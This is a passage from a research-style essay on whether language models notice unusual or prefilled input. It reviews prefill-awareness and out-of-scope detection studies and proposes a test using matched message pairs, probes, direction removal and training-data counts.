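Asvin G. and Lindsey examined how Llama 3.1 70B makes this judgment. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, prefilled its answer with "Haggis is", and had it finish the answer and report whether someone else had written the opening. For the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the information that attention retrieves from the user's request with the corresponding information from a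 request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a food, replacing the request could make it claim that someone had prefilled the answer. This worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that it makes the comparison only when it has to report. The comparison doesn't use the directions that encode surprise.

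Asvin G. and Lindsey think the model compares the reply with an intention stored at the tokens of the request. But the replacement also supplied information about a different request. "Haggis is" is a natural answer to a request to describe haggis, so the model may have been comparing the reply with what the user seemed to have asked. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is less open to this objection because the request stayed the same.

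### How often models recognise a prefill

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models notice when someone else has written part of their replies. They asked harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept those it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted assistant text arguing for the opposite choice, and later asked the model whether someone else had written any of the assistant's text.

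Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and gave no false alarms. With the most effective prompting, it recognised 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It often returned to its usual preference without reporting the insertion.

| Location of the inserted text | Reported it but went along with it | Returned to its usual view without reporting it |
|---|---|---|
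| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

A model's reports can therefore miss many cases in which the inserted text conflicted with its preferences and it returned to its usual preference. But this return doesn't prove that the model recognised the text as foreign, since it may have preferred independent games all along.

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced replies in existing conversations. When asked about the replacements, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 14 models, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers only asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced reply, and they rarely did. A test that relies on a chatbot commenting on something unusual without being asked could therefore greatly underestimate what it can recognise.

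Wang and colleagues conclude that models partly rely on superficial cues in the text. Anthropic's models were much more likely to recognise inserted reasoning when a different model had rephrased it, and less likely when it imitated the target model's own replies. In one case, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake. An outsider familiar with Claude's style might notice the same cues, so these detection rates alone are not evidence of privileged access.

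### Why the assistant's turn is a special case

A chatbot predicts its own reply much more specifically than a user's message, because developers train it to produce the assistant's turns and usually leave the user's out of the training loss. It may also settle on what it will say before it starts. When Asvin G. and Lindsey repeated a request to think of a food 50 times, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B chose from fewer foods than the base version. When they prefilled the reply with a particular food after this open request, the chat version's later predictions were less certain than when the user had asked for that food, while the base version's were more certain.

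Chat models are also more certain when processing their own text. In a comparison of five models, each had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The effect was absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and largest in those with around 70 billion, at 0.1 to 0.4 nats. In OLMo 3 32B, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to the model's own text elsewhere in the prompt.

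This certainty makes text the model didn't write stand out in its replies. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal S of 4.6 nats. Its surprise relative to the entropy H of the model's prediction, (S − H) / H, is 229 at Llama's median entropy for its own chat replies (0.02 nats), but only 1.6 at the median for web text (1.74 nats). A strange word may therefore contradict a nearly certain prediction in a reply but be one of many unlikely possibilities in a user's message.

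A prefilled reply also conflicts with something the model can compare it with, such as a planned answer or a stable preference. At the start of a conversation, a model can generate plausible user messages but has no reason to settle on one. Almost any particular message is improbable, so low probability alone is little reason to call it unusual.

### Whether the results apply to users' messages

Some of the same mechanisms do seem to apply to users' messages. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that an unexpectedly surprising token had a similar effect on the entropy of the next prediction in chats and in ordinary web text, and in the base and chat versions of Llama. A strange word from a user should therefore also affect the model's later predictions.

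The evidence about reports doesn't carry over as easily. The ability to recognise a prefill seems to depend on comparing a reply with a request or an intention, and a model has neither to compare with a user's first message. The ability to report an inserted concept depends partly on a prompt that explains what to look for, and normal text is unlikely to produce hidden states like those in the experiments. Song and colleagues found no privileged access for the text of the input itself, even with random words.

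A chatbot might still give a reliable answer about an odd message, because it can read the message and has learned a great deal about how people write. These experiments give little reason to think the answer would draw on the model's own surprise. None of them tested this with odd but natural messages that a real user might send.

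## A test of input awareness for a chatbot

This proposed test combines published methods to examine the probability a model assigns to an odd but natural message, the model's hidden states, and what the chatbot does and says about the message. The tester decides what counts as usual, writes matched pairs of messages, takes measurements for each of the four questions, and compares the results with simple baselines.

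### Out-of-scope requests in earlier chatbots

Developers of older chatbots faced a narrower version of the problem. A banking assistant could carry out only a fixed list of actions, called intents, such as transferring money. It had to detect requests for anything else, or it would carry out the wrong action.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for testing this, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 in-scope requests, covering 150 intents, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Crowd workers wrote both kinds in the same way, so style doesn't show which requests are out of scope. Only about 69% of the requests meant to be out of scope actually were, so the researchers had to check them by hand. The best classifier chose the right intent for 97% of in-scope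 requests, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

Language models catch more out-of-scope requests. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents and let it answer that a request was out of scope. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) had used the same method with open models. Without any training examples, Claude caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. However, the published scores imply that Claude also wrongly flagged about 158 of the 4,500 in-scope requests, while RoBERTa wrongly flagged only about 11.

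These results show that a model can apply a boundary stated in its prompt, which doesn't require any expectation from training. Rodrigues and Vas also divided the intents between two imaginary apps and gave Claude one app's list at a time. Claude chose the right intent about 94% of the time for both apps, even though requests in scope for one were out of scope for the other. A general chatbot has no such list, and a question about sports teams is an ordinary message for it, so the tester has to define what is usual.

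### How often a detector is right when it fires

In CLINC150's test set, 18% of requests are out of scope. Unusual messages are probably much rarer in real use, and this greatly affects how far one can trust a detector. If r is the share of messages that are unusual, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of usual messages that it wrongly flags, then

P(unusual | flagged) = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

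Suppose 1% of messages are unusual, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the usual ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 90 of the 100 unusual ones and 990 of the 9,900 usual ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

A high AUROC doesn't prevent this. If the scores of usual and unusual messages follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with these rates has an AUROC of about 0.965. For half of its flags to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

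The same calculation changes the comparison on CLINC150. If only 1% of requests were out of scope, Claude's flags would be right about 20% of the time and RoBERTa's about 70%, even though Claude catches far more of the out-of-scope requests. Which model is better depends on how the chatbot responds to a flag. An unnecessary "Did you mean…?" delays the user by a few seconds, but an unnecessary refusal leaves them without an answer.

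The test therefore needs many usual messages. If a chatbot gives no false alarms on n of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 100 messages, that limit is 3%. If a chatbot had that rate and caught 90% of unusual messages, only 23% of its alarms would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 0.9% takes about 330 usual messages with no false alarms.

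### Step 1: choose the reference distribution

Post-training prompts are a good reference distribution for this test because they are the messages the model was trained to answer. Most companies keep them secret, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes all the training data for its OLMo models.

OLMo 2 32B Instruct is the most convenient model to test, because a free tool called infini-gram can count how often any phrase occurs in the model's training data. The tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted in dictionary order by the text that follows. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the tool only has to find the first and last. It finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list where they could be, which takes about 42 halvings for a single list of 4.6 trillion tokens.

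infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists an index for this model with 3.2 billion documents. The totals match those in *OLMoTrace* (2025), which cover every stage of training, including 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data. Another index covers only pre-training. Subtracting its count from the full one shows how often a phrase appeared in later stages. The post-training data are also small enough to download and search directly.

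The training data for the newer Olmo 3 is harder to search. Ai2 offers all of it for download, including a pre-training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025), but infini-gram lists no index for it. Ai2's own tool, OlmoTrace, works with Olmo 3, but it highlights the longest passages in the model's reply that also occur word for word in the training data. This test needs to look up the user's message instead.

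Counts are easy to get wrong:

- **Spelling variants.** The search is exact, so a capital letter or a curly apostrophe changes the result. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which counts phrases in several training collections, adds up the variants.
- **False zeros.** A failed query can look like a count of zero. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, began every batch with a phrase known to be present, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and rejected the batch if that returned zero.
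- **Joint searches.** When a query asks for two common words near each other, infini-gram examines only a sample of documents and can wrongly return zero. Its documentation gives "birds" and "oil" as an example.
- **Long passages.** A 140-word paragraph from a classic novel typically returns zero, even though the training data contain many copies of the book, because the copies differ in punctuation and line breaks.

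The tester should therefore count short, distinctive phrases rather than whole messages, and use a sample to estimate how common a kind of message is. For example, they could draw 10,000 random post-training prompts and label each one's language, task and layout. If none of them mixes three languages in one sentence, such prompts probably make up less than 0.03% of the total.

Surprisal can't replace these counts. Nik Khah tested whether OLMo 2 1B's surprisal could distinguish sentences in its training data from similar sentences that were absent, most of which were made by changing one word. For sentences from the middle of novels, the AUROC was 0.60, and it was no higher for sentences with hundreds of copies in the training data than for those with fewer than ten. It reached 0.83 only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

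### Step 2: write matched pairs

The tester then writes pairs of messages that differ in familiarity but have the same length, format, topic and difficulty. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with drug names in *What's in a Name?*. For each real drug, such as ampicillin, they made up one name with the same ending (dimicillin) and another with no medical part (dimiglimto), keeping the lengths close. They searched the web to check that the made-up names with real endings did not belong to any medicine.

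In one study, ten models generally treated made-up drug names like dimicillin as real more often than names like dimiglimto. A familiar part, such as "-cillin", can make an unfamiliar input seem ordinary, so the test should include some intermediate cases of this kind.

The table gives three example pairs, each unusual in a different way.

| What is unusual | Usual message | Unusual message |
|---|---|---|
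| A word | My alpacas weigh 60 kg each. Can two of them ride in a lift that holds 100 kg? | My plorns weigh 60 kg each. Can two of them ride in a lift that holds 100 kg? |
| The mix of languages | How long should I boil an egg if I want the yolk soft? | How lange should I cuire an egg if I want the tuorlo soft? |
| The repetition | A 12-sentence account of a trip to Lisbon, then "Which city did we visit?" | "We flew to Lisbon in the spring." 12 times, then "Which city did we visit?" |

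In the first pair, the message contains every fact needed for the answer, so the invented word shouldn't make the question harder. In the second pair, German, French and Italian words replace three English ones. The third pair separates unusualness from surprisal, because the repeated sentences are much easier to predict than the normal account. A signal that only tracks surprisal would be higher for the normal account. The tester should adjust the wording until both messages in a pair have about the same number of tokens.

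Hard questions can change a model's hidden states even when they are familiar, so the tester should also control for difficulty. The tester should discard pairs where the model answers one message correctly more often than the other, and add some hard but ordinary questions, such as whether 17 alpacas weighing 63.7 kg each can ride in a lift that holds 1,080 kg. (They can't, because together they weigh 1,082.9 kg.) If a signal is stronger for this question than for the one about plorns, it is probably tracking difficulty.

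Usual and unusual messages should also appear equally often as multiple-choice questions and as free text, because Devbunova found that a probe meant to detect context could be detecting layout instead.

Editing a usual message to make an unusual one can also give misleading results. Nik Khah replaced one word in each of 92 sentences with a near-synonym. OLMo 2 predicted the original better in at least 92% of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token. In the 1B and 7B models, this gap was no larger for sentences with hundreds of copies in the training data than for those with fewer than ten. The gap mostly reflected the original writer's better choice of word. A chatbot that flags an edited message may likewise be reacting to clumsy writing, so some of the usual messages should be clumsy too.

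Both messages in a pair should come from the same writer. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seemed depended on which model had written it, even after other models had rewritten up to nine of its last messages. It also helps to follow Larson and colleagues, who put all of each worker's in-scope requests into either the training data or the test data so that a classifier couldn't gain from recognising a worker's style.

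### Step 3: measure the four questions

**Probability.** The tester computes the perplexity of each message under the chat model, and the likelihood ratio between the base and chat versions. Both are possible because OLMo 2's weights are public. The ratio may be uninformative if the developers masked the user's tokens in post-training. The tester takes the difference within each pair and averages the differences separately for each kind of unusualness.

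**Encoding.** The tester records the hidden state at the last token of each message and trains a probe to tell usual messages from unusual ones. The tester trains the probe on two of the three kinds of unusual message and tests it on the third, in all three combinations. A probe that only detects non-English words, for instance, will fail on the repeated sentences about Lisbon. Success on a new kind suggests that the model has a more general signal for unusual input.

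The tester first checks whether the chatbot responds differently to unusual messages without being prompted to. Mo and colleagues counted a reply as uncertain if it hedged, suggested a misspelling, asked for clarification, or guessed from the drug's name and said the guess was uncertain. Another language model can do this scoring, with people checking a sample. The tester must also count the same signs in replies to usual messages. When Mo and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, the models expressed more doubt about invented drugs, but also slightly more about real ones.

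If behaviour does differ, the next step is to remove the direction that separates usual from unusual hidden states. If u is that direction, with length 1, and m is the average of u · h over usual messages, the tester replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (u · h − m) · u

An unusual message then looks average along u but is otherwise unchanged. Suppose the chatbot asks for clarification on 30% of unusual messages and 5% of usual ones, and removing u lowers the first figure to 8%. The gap has shrunk from 25 points to 3, so most of it depended on u. Removing u should barely affect the chatbot's accuracy on ordinary questions, and removing random directions instead should barely affect the gap. The tester should also try several layers at once, because changing a single layer often has little effect.

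Finally, the tester asks, "Was my message unusual compared with the messages you normally get?" Half of the time, the tester should replace "unusual" with "ordinary" to cancel out any tendency to say yes. If a chatbot calls 70% of unusual messages and 65% of usual ones unusual, its answers give almost no evidence that it can tell them apart.

The best wording differs between models, so the tester can choose it using 20% of the pairs, as Li and colleagues did with their transcripts, and report results only for the rest. The tester should ask some questions before the chatbot replies to the message, because afterwards it might infer from its own reply that the message was odd.

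### Step 4: compare with baselines

A good score means little unless it beats methods that have no access to the model's expectations.

The cheapest baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. One version uses word counts. Another uses the training data directly, through what *infini-gram* calls an ∞-gram model. For each token w, it finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the data, and checks how often w came next:

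P∞(w) = count(longest run followed by w) / count(longest run)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the full definition. Suppose the data contain "natural language" but never "love natural language". In "I love natural language processing", the probability of "processing" is then the fraction of occurrences of "natural language" in the data that are followed by "processing". The method uses only a very large table of counts. If its scores predict the chatbot's answers as well as a probe does, the test has not shown that hidden states are needed to explain those answers.

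An untrained network is another baseline. If a probe can separate the pairs using a network with random weights, the tokens themselves must differ in some simple way. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can show when a real signal appears. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, provides 1,707 checkpoints for five small base models. These models have no chat training, so they suit the measurements of probability and encoding better than the questions about reports. Four fifths of their layers are also recurrent, so the results might not apply to standard transformers.

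The most important comparison for reports is with a similar model that reads the same message, as in the studies of introspection. Open training data can make this comparison more precise. Nik Khah found 747 sentences in the training data of both OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older open family. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15, so many sentences were much more common in one family's data than in the other's. If exposure matters, the family trained on a sentence more often should predict it better. Within each novel, the correlation between the difference in counts and the difference in surprisal had the expected sign, but was only −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter models.

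Comparing whole novels gave a correlation of −0.94, but this was based on six points and probably reflected which authors each model family predicted better. A tester should therefore compare messages only with others of the same kind. If a chatbot's reports depend on exposure as weakly as surprisal does, detecting the dependence would take about 1,200 messages.

A cheaper and stronger option is to create the difference deliberately. The tester fine-tunes two copies of the same chatbot on the same number of conversations. One copy gets many messages that mix languages, and the other gets many with repeated sentences. Both also get the same ordinary conversations, and no reply comments on how common a message is. The tester then asks both copies about both kinds of message.

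Someone who reads only the text can't tell which kind of message is familiar to which copy. If each copy more often gives the label "unusual" to the kind the other was trained on, its answers must depend on its own training. The answers may still come from a rough signal such as fluency, but that signal would be internal to the model. The test only covers expectations learned in fine-tuning, and those from pre-training may be harder for a model to report.

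### Which results would support or refute awareness

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Surprisal differs within pairs, but no probe works on a new kind of unusualness | Expectation in the modest sense only |
| A probe works on new kinds and beats the text-only and untrained baselines, but removing its direction changes nothing | The model encodes unusualness, with no evidence that it uses it |
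| The chatbot asks for clarification more often about unusual messages, and removing the direction reduces this | Input awareness in behaviour |
| The chatbot calls unusual messages unusual, but another model's answers are just as accurate | Good reading of the text, with no evidence of access to its own expectations |
| Two copies with different fine-tuning give opposite answers about the same messages | Input awareness in reports |

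A failed probe is only weak evidence against awareness, because the model could encode unusualness in a way that a simple probe can't detect. The evidence would be much stronger if the chatbot also behaved the same way towards both messages in each pair and was equally likely to call either one unusual. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to the kinds of message tested, since a chatbot might miss an invented word but react strongly to a document dated after its training cutoff.

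The repeated sentences are especially informative. If the chatbot asks about the odd words but treats the repetition as normal, it may be responding to surprisal. If it asks about both, surprisal can't be the whole explanation, but the chatbot may have learned separate responses to foreign words and to repetition. To rule that out, the probe has to work across kinds of unusual input.

Results may also disagree. Suppose a chatbot never comments on the mixed-language question but says, when asked, that it was unusual. Post-training may have taught it not to comment, so its silence shouldn't be taken as evidence that it didn't notice. If a chatbot instead asks for clarification but then denies that anything was odd, it would be using information that it can't report.

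### Testing through an interface without weights

A tester can usually measure only what a commercial chatbot does and says. The tester can still compare clarification requests, hedging, accuracy and direct answers within each pair, and compare the chatbot with others given the same messages. The tester should use a fixed version of the model if the company offers one, start a new conversation for each message, and send the messages in random order.

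These results can show that a chatbot reacts when a message is unusual, which is what many users care about. But they can't show whether it encodes unusualness without acting on it, or whether it relies on its own expectations when it correctly reports that a message is unusual.

If a company lets customers fine-tune a model, testers can remove much of this uncertainty by running the experiment with two copies, which doesn't require access to the weights. Testers who can't fine-tune the model can still set up expectations inside the conversation. They might show the chatbot 50 messages sent to an imaginary garden centre and ask whether a new message about a train ticket fits, then repeat this with 50 messages sent to a railway company. The answer should change from no to yes. As with CLINC150, success would show only that the chatbot can apply a boundary it has just been given.

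### When the test enters the training data

One objection is that a fixed set of unusual messages won't stay unusual. Once the pairs are online, developers may train models on them, and a model trained on a page containing "plorns" has already seen the word. This could already affect the results on CLINC150, which dates from 2019. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes how to download the collection's test requests with the correct labels.

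A tester can replace the items each time. The question about plorns is a template, and a program can change its invented word, weights and type of vehicle. Before using a new word, the tester can search for it in the training data or, for a closed model, on the web. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* describes a free service that counts strings in large collections of web pages, including one from early 2025. A count of zero doesn't rule out that the word appears in newer pages or a company's private data.

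New items solve only part of the problem, because a chatbot can also become familiar with a kind of message. If developers train it on thousands of questions with invented words and on replies that call them strange, it will learn to call such questions strange. Those replies might still help users, but they would no longer be evidence that the chatbot had compared a message with its expectations. Testers would have to keep finding new kinds of unusual message and leave some unpublished.

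The experiment with two copies is less vulnerable to leaked messages, because both copies start from the same model and so have seen the same leaked messages and learned the same stock remarks. If they disagree about which messages are unusual, the leak can't explain the difference.
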